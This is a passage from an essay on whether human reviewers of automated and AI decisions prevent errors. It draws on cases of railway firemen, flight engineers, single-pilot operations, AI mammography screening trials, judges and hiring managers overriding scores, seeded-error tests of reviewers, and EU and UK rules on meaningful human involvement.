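Ideally, an organisation would test this by removing the reviewer from randomly chosen cases and changing nothing else. In practice, managers and regulators usually remove people first where it already looks safe, so good results there are weak evidence about harder cases. They also tend to remove people when new technology arrives. If accidents then fall, the new equipment may have made up for the loss of someone useful.

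### Firemen on diesel locomotives

Firemen on steam locomotives fed the fire and tended the boiler. Diesel locomotives have no fire, but US railways kept firemen on them for decades, and the union argued that safety required it. The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported that a presidential commission had studied the question for thirteen months and considered firemen unnecessary except on passenger trains. The unions refused to negotiate on that basis.

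To prevent a national strike, Congress ordered both sides to accept the decision of an arbitration board. Congress had never passed such a law before, according to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a panel that President Nixon appointed when the dispute resumed.

The 1963 arbitrators found no evidence for the common charge that railways were paying firemen to do nothing. They thought firemen did useful work but did not think every freight and yard diesel needed one to run safely and efficiently. On long-distance freight trains, the head brakeman usually rode in the cab too. The award let railways drop most firemen, and about 18,000 jobs disappeared. The union could still keep firemen on 10% of freight and yard crews, choosing those crews on grounds of safety or excessive workload.

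By 1970 the union wanted many of those jobs back. Its experts presented statistics linking a rise in accident rates to the loss of firemen, and doctors described the stress on engineers who worked without a fireman. The union also pointed out that firemen had been the main source of new engineers, who were now in short supply. The railways replied that the accident figures had little or nothing to do with firemen and that newer technology had made the job even less necessary. Restoring all 18,000 jobs would have cost the railways another $233 million a year, bringing their total bill for firemen to about two thirds of their net operating income.

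The 1970 board sided with the railways on safety. It noted that the neutral members of every earlier panel had found no need for firemen on freight and yard diesels except in rare conditions, and it thought the new evidence was too weak to change that finding. Its conclusions include no accident rates, so they don't show how large the claimed rise in accidents was.

Accident rates would have been hard to interpret anyway. If the union kept firemen on the most dangerous runs, trains with firemen could have had more accidents than trains without them, even if the firemen prevented some. Comparing accidents before and after 1963 avoids that problem, but other things on the railways changed in those years too.

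The board recommended that existing firemen keep their jobs, that railways hire no new ones, and that a new job combine the work of firemen and brakemen. In 1972 the two sides agreed to phase out the fireman's job. So governments and unions can protect workers without claiming that safety depends on them.

### The third person in the cockpit

US airlines had a similar dispute over the flight engineer, a third crew member who looked after an aircraft's engines, fuel and electrical systems. In August 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration allowed airlines to fly a new jet, the DC-9-80, with two pilots and no engineer. The Air Line Pilots Association objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that President Reagan appointed a task force after a deal with the union that averted a walkout.

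*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) sets out the arguments for and against three-person crews, along with a great deal of evidence. Supporters said that a third pair of eyes helped to avoid collisions, that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed, and that two people could become overloaded, especially if one fell ill. Manufacturers, airlines and many pilots replied that automation had cut the workload. They thought a third person with little to do might get bored and distract the others.

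McLucas and colleagues rejected the idea that one side cared only about jobs and the other only about profit. They also noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they knew. Those used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those used to two-person crews tended to see no difference.

The task force compiled accident rates for US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It counted an accident as crew-related if investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

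| | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. Three-person crews did better in the last row, but their aircraft made longer flights. Since most accidents happen near airports, rates per departure are usually the fairer comparison.

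Only 74 accidents were crew-related, and the published rates imply that about 23 involved two-person crews and 51 involved three-person crews. By a rough calculation, the true accident rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half the three-person rate to almost 40% above it. The evidence therefore gave no sign that the third person prevented accidents, but it could not rule out a substantial benefit.

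Data on smaller incidents were mixed. In near misses that three-person crews had noticed in time to act, the third member saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. That is about the share expected if all three were equally likely to see it first, and the two pilots might have seen it a moment later. Two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude more often, but three-person crews reported more near collisions per departure. Pilots filed both kinds of report voluntarily, so the differences may partly reflect who chose to report.

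In a 1969 study, United Air Lines and the pilots' union claimed that the third crew member on Boeing 737s noticed more traffic and more missed procedures than either pilot. If so, the extra person caught mistakes without visibly reducing accidents. Some of those mistakes may have been harmless, and the pilots might have corrected others in time on their own. A reviewer's list of catches can therefore overstate what would go wrong without the reviewer.

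The comparison also mixed crew size with technology, because manufacturers had designed the two-person aircraft to need less work from the crew. The 737 was a better test, since most airlines flew it with two people and a couple flew it with three. But there were few incidents to compare. For example, two-person crews had five rule violations and three-person crews had three.

Two-person crews had flown more than 19 million departures when McLucas and colleagues concluded that their safety record was statistically indistinguishable from that of three-person crews. McLucas and colleagues saw no safety reason to add a third crew member to the DC-9-80 or the planned Boeing 757 and 767.

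The cases of firemen and flight engineers are only indirect evidence about human reviewers, because neither group had to approve a machine's output before it took effect. The cases do show how people argue over a job that protects both safety and wages.

### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft makers have since proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls for part of a long flight while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, brought together the results, including those from a large survey and two simulator experiments.

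In one simulated emergency, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to. The crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. A single error in a simulator cannot show how often a second pilot prevents an accident, but the researchers found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this kind of cross-check.

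The second pilot also notices if the first one falls ill, which one simulation suggested takes about 90 seconds on average. Sensors that track a pilot's eyes or heart rate are less accurate than a colleague, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired. A colleague can also see odd behaviour and ask about it. If the pilot flying collapses while the other is asleep, the other has to wake up and take over, and grogginess can last up to 35 minutes.

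Some results were more reassuring. Crews who had just ended a rest period early handled a simulated engine fire as well as other crews, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. The Flight Safety Foundation described another simulator study in which two-person crews used checklists more consistently during failures such as a fuel leak.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that the arrangement is as safe as having two pilots at the controls. That conclusion doesn't show that the arrangement would cause more accidents. EASA treated the uncertainty as a reason to keep the second pilot on duty, whereas the 1981 task force took uncertain evidence as a reason not to require the extra person.

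Both decisions make sense. Two-person crews had already flown millions of passengers by 1981, but airlines have no comparable record of one pilot flying alone for hours while the other rests. Removing the flight engineer also left two people to check each other, whereas a pilot flying alone has no one else to check their work.

### Removing the second radiologist

European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, and several have tested whether AI can take over some of that reading. The best evidence comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists found more cancers with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains how the trial worked.

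The trial randomly assigned women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, so AI replaced the second reader for about nine women in ten.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
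| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if the woman has no further screening. They are a good test of removing the second radiologist, because they include cancers that radiologist might have caught. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that the rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit of the confidence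 interval was an 18% increase, so the AI group passed.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction. But the difference was only 11 cancers and could easily be chance. The trial is good evidence that replacing most second readings with AI did little or no harm, and weaker evidence that it prevented interval cancers.

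The AI group also had 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found later, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm. Most of the 76 were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, so it will take longer to learn how much the women benefited.

At least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram that the software scored, and could refer difficult ones to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. Radiologists could see the software's risk score from the start, but had instructions to read the image before turning on its marks for suspicious areas. This may have protected them from the problem in the British reading experiment, where people found fewer of the cancers that the software had not marked. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that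 the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

The trial also added AI when it removed a reader, so it cannot show what either change would have done alone. In New York, Mitchell Katz wants to go further and have no radiologist look at scans the software has passed.

A Spanish trial of 31,301 women came closer to that plan. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared two ways of reading the same women's images. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every image. Under the AI strategy, the software alone cleared the images it rated low risk, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

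The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also recalled 14.8% more women, more than the trial allowed for. Detection and recalls both rose with standard digital mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

These totals favour Katz, but they combine two effects. The software may have missed some cancers that radiologists would have found in the low-risk images, while helping radiologists find more in the others. A hospital whose radiologists already used AI on every image would already have much of the gain, and might see only the loss from no longer having them read the low-risk images. Standard reading also continued alongside the AI strategy, so none of the women had to rely on the software alone.

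Other studies suggest that removing more readers makes a small difference either way. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, replacing one of two radiologists with AI led to 4% more cancers found (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists (confidence interval 7% fewer to 4% more), according to the review article *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. But "AI alone" still involved people, because images with a high enough AI score went to a conference for discussion, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

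Which reader the AI replaces may matter too. RSNA describes a Danish study that used more than 249,000 past mammograms to estimate the effect of using AI in different roles. Replacing the first radiologist maintained the detection rate, while replacing the second reduced sensitivity, the share of cancers found, by 1.5%. Across a national programme, even that small loss would mean more women with missed cancers.

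### People with AI compared with AI alone

Experiments can remove the human more cleanly than hospitals can, by having people, an AI, and people with the AI all do the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments from 2020 to 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

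People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination beat both, by 0.46, when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

These results mostly concern older AI systems, and Recchia and colleagues note that the overall loss did not appear when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. They again found that people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53. In the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

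The analysis doesn't quite measure what happens when the human is removed, because in some of the experiments the human did better than the AI. In decision tasks, though, AI alone did better on average than people alone. Many participants were also working with the AI on a task rather than approving finished outputs. Results were better when people and AI did separate parts of the job, but the analysis cannot show that dividing the work was the cause.

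The analysis includes only published, peer-reviewed experiments, so it lags behind the newest models. A few medical studies are more recent. *AI Consilium* (2026), an article on AI second opinions, describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. It also reports that neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone. In an earlier trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than those without it, but they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

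Physicians may fail to improve on the AI because they reject good advice, accept bad advice, or both. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. A citation that supported the model's advice raised the rate at which they adopted correct recommendations from 34% to 77%, but it also lowered the rate at which they resisted incorrect ones from 92% to 35%.

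Radiologists seem to have a different problem. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and his collaborators. The AI did better than about three quarters of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated their own view and the AI's as separate evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

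People can also make an AI's answers worse. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers gave models misleading opinions from a clinician. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points. Versions that reasoned for longer were more accurate to begin with and lost 1.7 to 4.4 points. A hospital that wants a second opinion from an AI should probably get the AI's answer before showing it the doctor's opinion.

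### Managers and judges who overrode a score

Some researchers have estimated the effect of removing human discretion in real workplaces. *Discretion in Hiring* (Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that had begun testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do, but managers could still hire anyone they liked.

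After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. The researchers then compared managers by how often they made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even when the applicants were similar. If those managers had known something useful that the test missed, their hires should have stayed longer.

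The researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers. Firms could therefore have done better, on average, by limiting exceptions. This need not mean removing managers completely, since a few exceptions may have been sound.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang asked a similar question about judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). In many US courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime if released before trial, and the judge can override its recommendation. The overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers therefore compared judges who handled similar cases but released different shares of defendants.

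The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random choices. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to use more relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

Taking away every judge's power to override would improve the average result but lose the contribution of the best judges. A court that could identify them would do better to let only them override. Judges might find that hard to accept, since they all hold the same authority, whatever their motives for using it. The study also measures success by what the algorithm tries to predict, but a judge may have other legitimate reasons for a decision, such as the harm jail would do to a defendant's children.

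### When removal does harm, and what averages hide

In past cases where removing a checker did no measurable harm, somebody else was usually left to catch mistakes. Freight trains still had an engineer and often a brakeman, airliners had two pilots, and in Sweden one radiologist read each mammogram. These cases show that an extra checker can be unnecessary, but they are weaker evidence for removing the only one.

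Whether results get worse depends at least as much on how good the system is as on how careful the reviewer is. Michigan's unemployment agency removed the only human reviewer from its fraud findings. The findings were wrong far more often without a person than with one, though the software was so bad that almost any review could have helped. Hiring tests and bail algorithms did better than most of the people who overrode them, so removing the human would have improved the average decision.

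Comparing average results can miss a change in the rate of rare disasters. Between 1971 and 1980, US passenger jets had between zero and one fatal accident per million departures each year. If the rate was 0.5 per million and removing a crew member doubled it, researchers would need about 50 million flights with each crew size for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Two-person crews had made only 19 million flights by the time of the task force's report, so their fatal accident rate could easily have doubled without being detectable in their good record.

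Near misses are more common than crashes, and researchers often count them instead. But in 1981 those counts contradicted each other, and a person who prevents many small incidents may not prevent a crash.

AI reviewers raise the same difficulty. Suppose a reviewer spoils one decision in 1,000 and prevents one disaster in every million cases. In a trial with 100,000 cases, the reviewer would spoil about 100 decisions, and nine times out of ten there would be no disaster to prevent. The trial would then seem to prove that the reviewer does only harm. Over a million cases, the reviewer would spoil about 1,000 decisions and prevent one disaster on average, so they would be worth keeping if that disaster were more than 1,000 times as bad as a spoiled decision.

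## How can a working reviewer be told from a nominal one?

Few organisations can remove the reviewer from 100,000 cases to see whether results get worse. Most judge reviewers by data they already collect, such as how often the reviewer agrees with the software, how long each case takes and whether the file contains a written reason. A nominal reviewer, who holds the post but provides no real oversight, can look good on all of these.

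### Agreement, overrides, time and reasons

If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99% of the time, and a reviewer who approves everything agrees 100% of the time. Their agreement rates differ by only one percentage point, even though the first reviewer catches every error and the second catches none.

Counting overrides doesn't help much, because the total mixes good changes with bad ones. With *p* as the AI error rate, *q* as the catch rate and *f* as the false override rate,

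override rate = *pq* + (1 − *p*)*f*

The table shows four imaginary reviewers who each check 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Outputs changed | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Changes 1% of outputs at random | 100 | 1 | 99 | 198 |
| Catches 60% of errors, spoils 0.2% of correct outputs | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 |

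A manager who ranked these reviewers by overrides would rate the random reviewer equal to the perfect one and above the useful but imperfect one in the last row.

Override rates are more informative if someone knows how often the AI is wrong. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the outputs they change, so the share of errors they catch can't exceed the override rate divided by the AI's error rate. Counsellors in Poland's job centres officially changed 0.58% of profiles. Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong, but if 10% were, those changes corrected at most about 6% of the errors. A low override rate is therefore strong evidence of rubber-stamping when the software is often wrong, but hardly any evidence when it is rarely wrong.

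Very short review times can rule out a proper check, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Longer times prove little, because a person can leave a file open while thinking about something else. Averages also don't show how reviewers divide their attention. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each of 95 easy cases and five minutes on each of five doubtful ones averages about 20 seconds per case, as does one who spends 20 seconds on every case. If the doubtful cases contain most of the errors, the first reviewer will probably catch more of them.

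Written reasons can be more revealing. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people using AI for high-stakes decisions justify each decision in their own words. A screener who notes that the caller said the father had moved out shows that they listened to the call, unlike one who writes only "agree with assessment". But people can approve an output unread and then write a plausible reason, or have a language model write one. And requiring reasons only for overrides, as in Poland, discourages overrides. An office could reduce that problem by also asking for reasons on a random sample of approvals.

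### How to run a seeded-error test

A more direct way to measure *q* is to place known mistakes among the real outputs and count how many the reviewer corrects. These mistakes can also give reviewers a reason to keep checking.

The mistakes have to resemble those the AI makes. Yin and colleagues describe two ways of getting them. An employer can alter a correct output, for example by changing a date or deleting an allergy, which is easy to do on a large scale. Or it can reuse old cases in which a person corrected the AI's mistake. These errors are realistic, but there may not be many of them.

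A test built from old mistakes is also biased, because it includes only mistakes that somebody noticed. A reviewer could do well on it and still miss the errors that everyone else misses. To find those errors, the organisation would have to pay experts to redo a random sample of old cases without seeing the AI's answers.

When outputs are numbers, the size of the mistake matters. Yin and colleagues note that a careful person may reasonably accept a very small error, while a very large one is easy to spot. An office testing benefit decisions might therefore avoid using test errors that are only a pound out or that make a payment ten times too high.

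The seeded cases then go into the reviewer's ordinary queue, in the same format as everything else. They should be fairly rare. If an office seeds errors in 5% of outputs and the AI is wrong in 1% of the rest, errors will be about six times as common as usual. Since people find a larger share of errors when errors are common, the test would probably overstate the reviewer's normal catch rate.

No seeded error may take effect. Closed or invented cases are safest, because no letter or prescription can follow from them. If the test alters a live case, the system should record the reviewer's answer and then restore the correct output, whatever the reviewer decided. Someone other than the reviewer should keep a list of the seeded cases and confirm that the correct version of each went out. The test should exclude urgent cases, because even a short delay could do harm. Hospitals have an extra reason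 to use invented patients, since a false finding left in a real record could mislead the next doctor.

If a reviewer's true catch rate, *q*, were 10%, the chance of missing 30 seeded errors in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A reviewer who misses all 30 therefore has a catch rate below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

At a seeding rate of 5%, a reviewer sees 30 seeded errors in 600 cases. Collecting 30 natural errors would take about 3,000 cases if *p* is 1%, and someone would have to recheck all of them to find the errors. At David Lubarsky's rate of three wrong negatives in 10,000, it would take about 100,000 cases. An office that seeds only 1% of outputs to keep errors rare also needs 3,000 cases, but it knows which outputs it seeded.

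Thirty seeded errors are enough to identify a reviewer who catches nothing, but not to compare two reasonable reviewers. A reviewer who catches 15 of 30 could have a true catch rate from about 31% to 69%. Narrowing that range to 40–60% would take about 120 seeded errors.

The test also has to measure *f*, the false override rate, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. To measure it, the office gives the reviewer outputs that experts have independently confirmed as correct and counts how many the reviewer changes. This part takes far more cases, because even a small *f* can do a lot of damage. If *p* is 1% and *q* is 50%, a reviewer with an *f* of about 0.5% wrongly changes as many outputs as they correct. To show with 95% confidence that *f* is lower than that, the reviewer would have to check about 600 correct outputs and change none of them.

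Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 40 seeded errors and wrongly changes 4 of 1,000 correct outputs. Then *q* is 45% and *f* is 0.4%. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the reviewer repairs 45 outputs in 10,000 and spoils about 40, a small improvement. If a new version is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the same reviewer repairs about 22 and spoils about 40. The office should therefore repeat the calculation whenever it upgrades the AI, and treat such a close result with caution, because four mistakes in 1,000 would fit a true *f* of anywhere from about 0.1% to 1%.

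### Objections to testing people this way

Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. Airport screeners found some projected threats easier to detect because they lay at odd angles, and a clumsy fake could stand out in an office too. Yin and colleagues think this matters less if finding an error takes much more work than fixing it. Someone proofreading a long AI-written text, for example, has to read it carefully to find even an easy mistake. They also argue that reviewers still have a reason to check as long as they can't be certain which cases are tests. Both arguments come from a mathematical model rather than workplace results. An employer could check for the problem by asking reviewers afterwards which cases they thought were fake.

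Staff may also resent being deceived. In the model of Yin and colleagues, reviewers know from the start what share of cases are seeded, so an employer can announce the tests without revealing which cases they are. Yin and colleagues also ask employers who use the method to ensure fair wages, transparent policies and respect for workers' autonomy. A reviewer kept in the loop for status has more to fear than most, because a bad score could be used to argue for abolishing the post. A union might accept the tests more readily if the employer agreed to respond to a bad result by first looking at workloads and evidence.

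The most serious objection is that people may do well only on familiar errors. A clinician who notices every wrong dose may still overlook a missing allergy, and an average over both would hide this. Reporting *q* separately for each type of error would help, as would regularly adding new types, but testers can't seed a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Failing a realistic test is therefore stronger evidence than passing one, because a reviewer who misses 30 plausible mistakes isn't providing much oversight, while one who catches them all may still miss an unfamiliar one.

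### Changes meant to make review work

One common proposal is to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's. This may help, since the British mammogram readers found more of the cancers the software had missed when they worked unaided. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-ray images with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, which would tend to raise both *q* and *f*. Recording an answer first did not make them slower.

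Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested a similar idea in 2021 with 199 people. They compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that forced people to think, for instance by making them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. An employer that chose software by asking reviewers what they liked might choose badly. The trial by Everett and colleagues showed, however, that it doesn't always matter whether people decide before or after seeing the AI's suggestion.

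If reviewers judge each case before seeing the AI's suggestion and the system saves their first answers, the organisation can also see how often they abandon a correct answer for a wrong suggestion, and whether they can still do the task unaided. But reviewers then have to do the whole task themselves. Judging only a random sample of cases this way would reduce the work and keep some of the benefit.

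Sending reviewers fewer and harder cases should give them more time for each and make errors less rare among the cases they see. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades, or on places where they expected the AI to be weak. The researchers had told them that university rules required a human overseer, so their position resembled that of a reviewer kept in the loop by regulation. But the workshops explored how people experienced the task, so they can't show which approach catches the most errors.

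Software can make errors in cases it rates with high confidence, and reviewers who are sent only the doubtful cases will miss them. With one version of the system in Yorke's experiment, reviewers would have seen almost none of its errors. An organisation that filters cases should therefore also send its reviewers a random sample of the high-confidence outputs. After studying radiologists, Alex Moehring and his collaborators argued that it is usually best to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, unless radiologists can learn to use the AI's predictions better.

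Explanations are a popular remedy with weak support. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kasneci and Kasneci conclude from several studies that explanations do not reliably match people's trust to how much the AI deserves, and Gaube and colleagues also describe the effectiveness of explanations as limited. Yet the experts in the workshops held by Faas and colleagues wanted to know more about how the AI reached its decisions. An explanation might still help if it gives the reviewer something to check, such as the passage in a patient's notes that the AI relied on. But even a citation can mislead, as it did in the trial with 46 physicians.

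Some laboratory evidence supports rotating people between tasks. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy reported that people monitoring automated engine gauges in a flight simulation caught more of the automation's later failures after temporarily doing the task themselves. This suggests that reviewers should sometimes do the underlying work, rather than just move from one approval queue to another. Nobody seems to have tested how often they would need to do it.

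A reviewer clearly needs the authority to refuse, but no trial described here varied that authority alone. Judges have plenty of it and often use it badly. Gaube and colleagues also list practical obstacles to using it, including the effort an intervention takes, the consequences of delay and the reviewer's own unwillingness to act. A reviewer with 15 seconds per case may need permission to send back the whole batch more than permission to change a single answer.

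### What European and UK law tests

A law can require that a person take part in a decision (presence), that the person be able to catch and correct errors (capacity), or that review reduce errors (results). European and UK rules now require capacity as well as presence, but mostly do not require results.

| Rule | Main requirement | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it | Capacity |
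| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using the system must assign suitable people to oversee it | Capacity |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Strict conditions apply to significant decisions made solely by automated means | Presence, and capacity through official guidance |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Safeguards apply to significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Presence, and capacity through official guidance |

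The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since explaining the errors in advance helped Skitka's students only a little.

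For systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. If they shared the check, each might rely on the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their oversight template to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These logs could help reveal rubber-stamping, but the article does not require anyone to calculate a catch rate. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a privacy association's guide for smaller firms, companies point to an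 organisational chart and assume that it is enough evidence of oversight. Such a chart is evidence that a reviewer is present, but only weak evidence that the reviewer has competence or authority.

Neither article applies yet. The 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex apply them from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that installs hiring software in 2027 and leaves its design unchanged might therefore never have to comply with either article.

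Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Regulators anticipated that organisations might try to avoid this restriction by adding a reviewer's signature. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that a decision can still count as solely automated if a person merely rubber-stamps it. European and British guidance said reviewers must check the recommendation and not "routinely" apply it.

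In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score can therefore still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when an employee of the lender makes the final choice.

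This looks at what people do with an output as well as who signs, so it improves on checking only that a person is present. But it measures reliance, which has the same weakness as an agreement rate. If the scores are accurate, a loan officer who studies every file and agrees with 99% of them may have much the same figures as one who accepts them without opening a file.

The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change, in force since 5 February 2026, as a move from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards, which include letting people contest a decision and obtain human intervention. The new Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO),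 the UK's data protection regulator, quotes this definition in *Meaningful human involvement* and says the involvement must be active, not a token gesture. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the matching part of the UK's Data Protection Act, now has the same definition for law enforcement.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, explains that human review has two legal functions in the UK. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a compliance task in its own right. Since the UK now allows more full automation, some organisations may have less reason to keep a nominal reviewer just to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions. They could automate openly and offer a proper human review to people who object.

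In March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A draft assessment of its effects, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The regulator's audit toolkit is more specific. The ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, adequate training and enough independence to challenge decisions, and to log each override with its reasons. It also suggests, but only as an option, "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. This is similar to a seeded-error test, and is closer to testing results than anything else in these rules and guides. Neither California's SB 947 nor any of the four rules in the table requires an organisation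 to find out how many errors its reviewers catch.
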